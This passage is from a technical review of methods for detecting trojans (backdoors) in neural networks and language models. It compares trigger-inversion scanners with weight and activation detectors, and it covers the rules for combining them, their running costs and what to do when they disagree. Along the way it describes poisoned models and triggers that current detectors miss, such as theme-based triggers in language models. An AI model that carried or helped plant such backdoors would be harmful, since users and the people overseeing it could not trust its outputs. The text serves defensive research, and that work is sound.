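| Shift in activations | 5,877 | 6,136 | 7,521 | 9,021 |

Sampling and the weight test separated the poisoned models from the clean ones at both sizes. The activation test barely separated them at the smaller size, where the shift was only 4% larger in the poisoned model than in the clean one. This internal detector would probably miss a trojan that a behavioural test and another internal detector both catch. Each size had only one clean model for comparison, so it is unclear how much the shifts vary between ordinary training runs.

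Pallakonda and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make two more poisoned versions of each model. Sampling and the weight test detected these as well, so there were no joint misses among the six poisoned models. Even if the six were independent, the true joint miss rate could be as high as 39%, and they are far from independent because they share a trigger, a payload and most of their training data. A defender might also not know which upload command to look for, as the researchers did, or be able to train a clean model by the same recipe as the suspect, which the weight test requires.

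Haselhorst and colleagues' sampling test compared their activation method with only part of a trigger search. They took 512 unprompted outputs from the Harry Potter model, imitating the step in which Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner extracts memorised text. Only one output was related to the trojan, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". The activation score ranked it second, behind a string of digits.

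On this model, the extraction step alone would probably have missed the trojan, while the activation method gave a strong signal. A likely reason is that the trigger was a theme users could express in many ways, so the training data contained no repeated phrase for the scanner to find. Haselhorst and colleagues used only one sampling setting and much shorter outputs than a full scan might produce, and they did not run the scanner's later steps. The result also comes from a single model, which the developers of the activation method trained.

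No published study appears to have run both a trigger scanner and an internal detector on a large set of trojaned language models and reported the two results for each model. BAIT's 150 open models would be a natural place to start, but BAIT makes few errors on them, so a test of overlap would also need trojans that current scanners often miss, such as those that produce varied outputs or use a theme as the trigger.

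## Using both families to check one model

A defender with a detector from each family must combine their results into one decision about a model. The simplest rules are to reject the model if either detector flags it, or only if both do. A third option is to run the detector that needs less compute first and use the other to check whatever it flags. Reese and colleagues include a proposal of this kind from the program's Indiana University Bloomington team, which runs weight analysis first and trigger inversion second.

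### Three rules on one batch of models

In the earlier invented example, trigger inversion misses 20 of 100 poisoned models and weight analysis misses 25, with 12 missed by both. Suppose there are also 400 clean models, and each detector wrongly flags 20 of them (5%), independently of the other, so that they share one false alarm.

| Rule | Trojans missed (of 100) | Clean models flagged (of 400) | Trigger searches needed |
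|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis alone | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Trigger inversion alone | 20 | 20 | 500 |
| Reject if either flags | 12 | 39 | 405 |
| Reject only if both flag | 33 | 1 | 95 |
| Loose weight screen, then inversion | 22 | 5 | 195 |

Rejecting a model if either detector flags it leaves only the 12 trojaned models that both detectors miss, but it raises the false alarm rate to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

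Part of the gain therefore comes from accepting almost twice as many false alarms. A defender who can accept a false-alarm rate of only 5% has to set each detector to about 2.5%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, inversion then misses about 30 trojans and weight analysis about 36. If their misses overlap as strongly as before, both detectors miss the same 20 or so trojans, which is no better than inversion alone at 5%. If their misses are independent, they have about 11 in common. The second detector is worth adding under this rule only if the overlap is small.

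Rejecting a model only if both detectors flag it has the opposite effect. It produces one false alarm but misses 33 trojans, because a trojan gets through if either detector misses it.

Screening by weights and then confirming by inversion gives the same verdicts as this second rule if the weight detector keeps its cut-off. The only benefit is less computation, because the defender runs the trigger search on the 95 flagged models instead of all 500. The search is not run on the 25 trojaned models that the screen misses, although it would have caught 13 of them.

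A detector used as a screen therefore needs a looser cut-off than one used alone. On the same bell curves, the weight detector can catch 95 of the 100 trojans if it also flags about 100 clean models. Suppose inversion would have caught two of the five trojans that the weight detector misses. The defender then runs inversion on about 195 models and misses 22 trojans, two more than with inversion alone, but has 5 false alarms instead of 20.

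This works only if the screen suits the models. Hossain and Oates (2024), in *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, trained a weight detector on TrojAI's Round 1 classifiers and got an AUC of 0.96 on that round's test models. When they trained it on classifiers of handwritten digits instead, the AUC fell to 0.66. A screen with that AUC would have to send about 86% of clean models on to the second check to catch 95% of the trojans, so it would save almost no work.

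The best rule also depends on how common trojans are. A fifth of the models in this batch are poisoned, but trojans may be rare among the models a buyer checks. If 100 of 10,000 models were poisoned, the "either" rule would flag 88 of them along with about 965 clean models, so only one flagged model in 12 would have a trojan. Under the "both" rule, about three in four flagged models would have one.

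A trained ensemble, like those TrojAI's testers built, can weigh the two detectors' scores instead of their verdicts, but it needs labeled models to train on.

### Ex-Ray as a filter for trigger search

Some hybrids use one family's output as the other's input. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) filters the triggers found by a scanner such as ABS, discarding those that look like natural patches. It checks whether each trigger works through the same internal features that already distinguish the two classes.

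1. Take clean images of the source class and the target class. Find the smallest set of features in a late layer such that swapping their values between the two groups also swaps the labels, in both directions. Record the set as a mask $M_1$, with a number from 0 to 1 for each feature.
2. Do the same for source images with and without the recovered trigger, which gives a second mask $M_2$.
3. Treat the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

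$$\sum_k \min\big(M_1[k],\,M_2[k]\big) > \beta\,\min\Big(\sum_k M_1[k],\ \sum_k M_2[k]\Big)$$

The threshold $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A second check can also mark a trigger as natural if each mask can replace the other. Ex-Ray classifies the model as clean if every recovered trigger is natural, so it applies the "both" rule to inversion and an activation test.

The results show the trade-off this rule implies. On Round 2 models with polygon triggers, ABS alone caught 254 of 276 trojans and wrongly flagged 218 of 552 clean models. Adding Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to 19 but also the trojans caught to 198, so misses rose from 22 to 78. Across the polygon and filter models of Rounds 2 to 4, Ex-Ray raised ABS's accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points. It raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25 points in Round 2, as false alarms fell from 332 to 73 and trojans caught fell from 180 to 127.

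This trade-off raises accuracy because these test populations had more clean than poisoned models. Liu and colleagues had also set ABS to search for large triggers, which produced many false alarms for Ex-Ray to remove. AUC on NIST's hidden test models is a fairer measure because it does not depend on a cut-off. It rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in Round 4. The activation test therefore probably added information, although the team tuned the combined pipeline and may not have tuned ABS alone as carefully.

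In one miss, Ex-Ray discarded the attacker's trigger because it shared many features with the natural difference between the source and target signs. The trigger was a red polygon, and the source sign had a red border while the target sign had a white one.

Ex-Ray cannot recover a trojan that the scanner missed, and Liu and colleagues say it offers little help when the scanner misses many. However, it can reduce misses indirectly by filtering out the extra false alarms that a wider search produces. In one test, the trigger was a mixture of two ordinary classes, such as a car and an airplane, which is too large for a normal search. With a higher size limit, ABS flagged all five poisoned models but also all 20 clean ones. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to four and still flagged all five poisoned models.

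### Weight gradients on triggered inputs

SRI used triggered inputs to improve weight analysis. Its detector runs the model on inputs that carry candidate triggers and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how strongly a small change to that weight would affect the model's error on those inputs. These gradients may reveal a trojan that is too diffuse to see in the weights when a trigger activates it. The detector summarizes each layer's gradients in histograms and passes the histograms to a classifier trained on labeled models.

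Reese and colleagues report that this raised SRI's AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 on the Round 11 image classifiers and from 0.67 to 0.91 on the malicious-PDF detectors. The baseline was SRI's own weight detector, which was weak. Without any triggered inputs, Huster and colleagues' linear classifier reached 0.99 on Round 11, and ICSI's weight statistics also did better on the PDF models.

On the Round 13 object-detection models, the gradient method had an AUC of 0.51, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues suggest that the inputs may not have activated any trojan, or that the round's varied triggers left inconsistent traces in the weights. SRI also recorded which objects the models confused on triggered inputs, and this method reached an AUC of 0.76 in the same round. If both methods used the same inputs, the inputs must have carried some signal, which supports the second explanation.

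The first explanation is that activation detectors also depend on trigger search, which limits how many trojans a hybrid can catch. Suppose a search activates the trojan in 70% of poisoned models. An internal test then recognises 95% of the activated trojans and wrongly flags 5% of models in which nothing has fired. The hybrid catches 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 68%, of the trojans. If the test recognised every activated trojan, the hybrid would still catch only 71.5%.

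If a gradient detector and a trigger scanner use the same search and both judge a model clean, the second result adds little to the first. A weight detector that needs no inputs complements trigger inversion better.

### Running costs

Weight analysis usually takes seconds per model. Reese and colleagues report that ICSI's detector took 540 to 2,974 seconds to judge all the models in each of six rounds. If it was timed on the test sets, that is about 3 to 12 seconds per model.

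Trigger inversion takes minutes or longer. Shen and colleagues timed K-Arm with its symmetry check at 204 to 341 seconds per model in Rounds 2 to 4, while Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours). Ex-Ray adds about 95 seconds to the 337 seconds that ABS takes. For language models, *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the slowest scan in BAIT's original evaluation took 2,395 seconds (40 minutes). In its own tests on code-writing models, that paper capped BAIT at six hours per model.

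These times come from different machines and models. Hossain and Oates ran several detectors on the same Round 1 test models. K-Arm took 1.7 times as long as their weight detector, Neural Cleanse 6.5 times and ABS 7.7 times. These gaps were much smaller than those in the other figures, partly because there were only five classes to search.

If a weight test takes 10 seconds per model and an inversion search takes 300, running inversion on all 500 models in the invented batch takes about 42 hours. The loose screen followed by inversion takes about 18 hours. The "either" rule takes 35 hours, because the defender can skip the search on models the weight detector already flagged.

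Screening does not always save time. ICSI's 34-hour run in Round 13 took about 11 minutes for each of the 185 test models. ODSCAN, the inversion method for object detectors, could scan a model in a few hundred seconds and had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for ICSI's detector. Screening weights this way would have taken longer than the searches it was meant to avoid, and it would also have missed trojans.

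The running times also exclude the time needed to produce the labeled models that a weight detector learns from, and K-Arm does not need these models.

### A recovered trigger or a probability

Successful inversion produces a trigger that other people can check. A defender can add it to new inputs, count how often the output changes, and send the result to the model's supplier. A weight detector returns only a probability, which the Indiana team lists as a weakness because it cannot conclusively prove that someone tampered with the model.

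The final-layer test of Fields and colleagues also identifies the suspected target label, which a defender could pass to the trigger search. For a model with 23 classes, this would cut the pairs of source and target classes from 506 to 22.

A working trigger doesn't prove tampering either. ODSCAN found that patches on clean object detectors could work more than half the time, about as often as some of the approximate triggers it recovered from trojaned detectors. It therefore also used the model's confidence in the objects it reported to tell clean detectors from trojaned ones.

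### When the detectors disagree

In the invented batch, inversion flags 32 models that weight analysis passes, and 13 of them are poisoned. Weight analysis flags 27 that inversion passes, and 8 of them are poisoned. If only 100 of 10,000 models were poisoned, the poisoned shares of these two groups would fall to about 3% and 2%, still far above the rate of about one in 750 among models that pass both tests. Disagreement between the tests is therefore a good reason to test a model further, but it is seldom enough to conclude that the model is poisoned.

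If only inversion flags the model, the defender can test the recovered trigger on new inputs and use K-Arm's symmetry check and Ex-Ray to see whether the trigger is a natural patch. If it works reliably and looks planted, the defender should reject the model, because normal-looking weights don't make the trigger harmless. A natural trigger isn't evidence of an attack, but Reese and colleagues warn that someone could still exploit it.

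If only weight analysis flags the model, the defender has no candidate trigger to test. The defender can first run the weight detector on clean models of the same architecture that went through the same fine-tuning and compression. If it flags those too, the flag probably comes from how the models were made. Otherwise, the defender can widen the trigger search to include other source classes, larger patches, image filters and new random starting points.

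Even if the search still finds nothing, the model may contain a trojan. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested ODSCAN on "scene-level" trojans in object detectors, and ODSCAN was 50% accurate in every setting. If half the models were poisoned, a trojan detector could get that score by giving every model the same verdict. The study's own detector, DistScan, averaged about 96% in two of the settings. It looks for a shift in the raw predictions that an object detector makes before it discards overlapping boxes.

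If the doubt remains, the defender can replace the model, monitor its inputs while it runs, or try to remove any trojan it may have. Reese and colleagues caution that removal lowers a clean model's accuracy somewhat without any benefit and may leave part of a real trojan in place. Replacing the model is safer if it controls something important.
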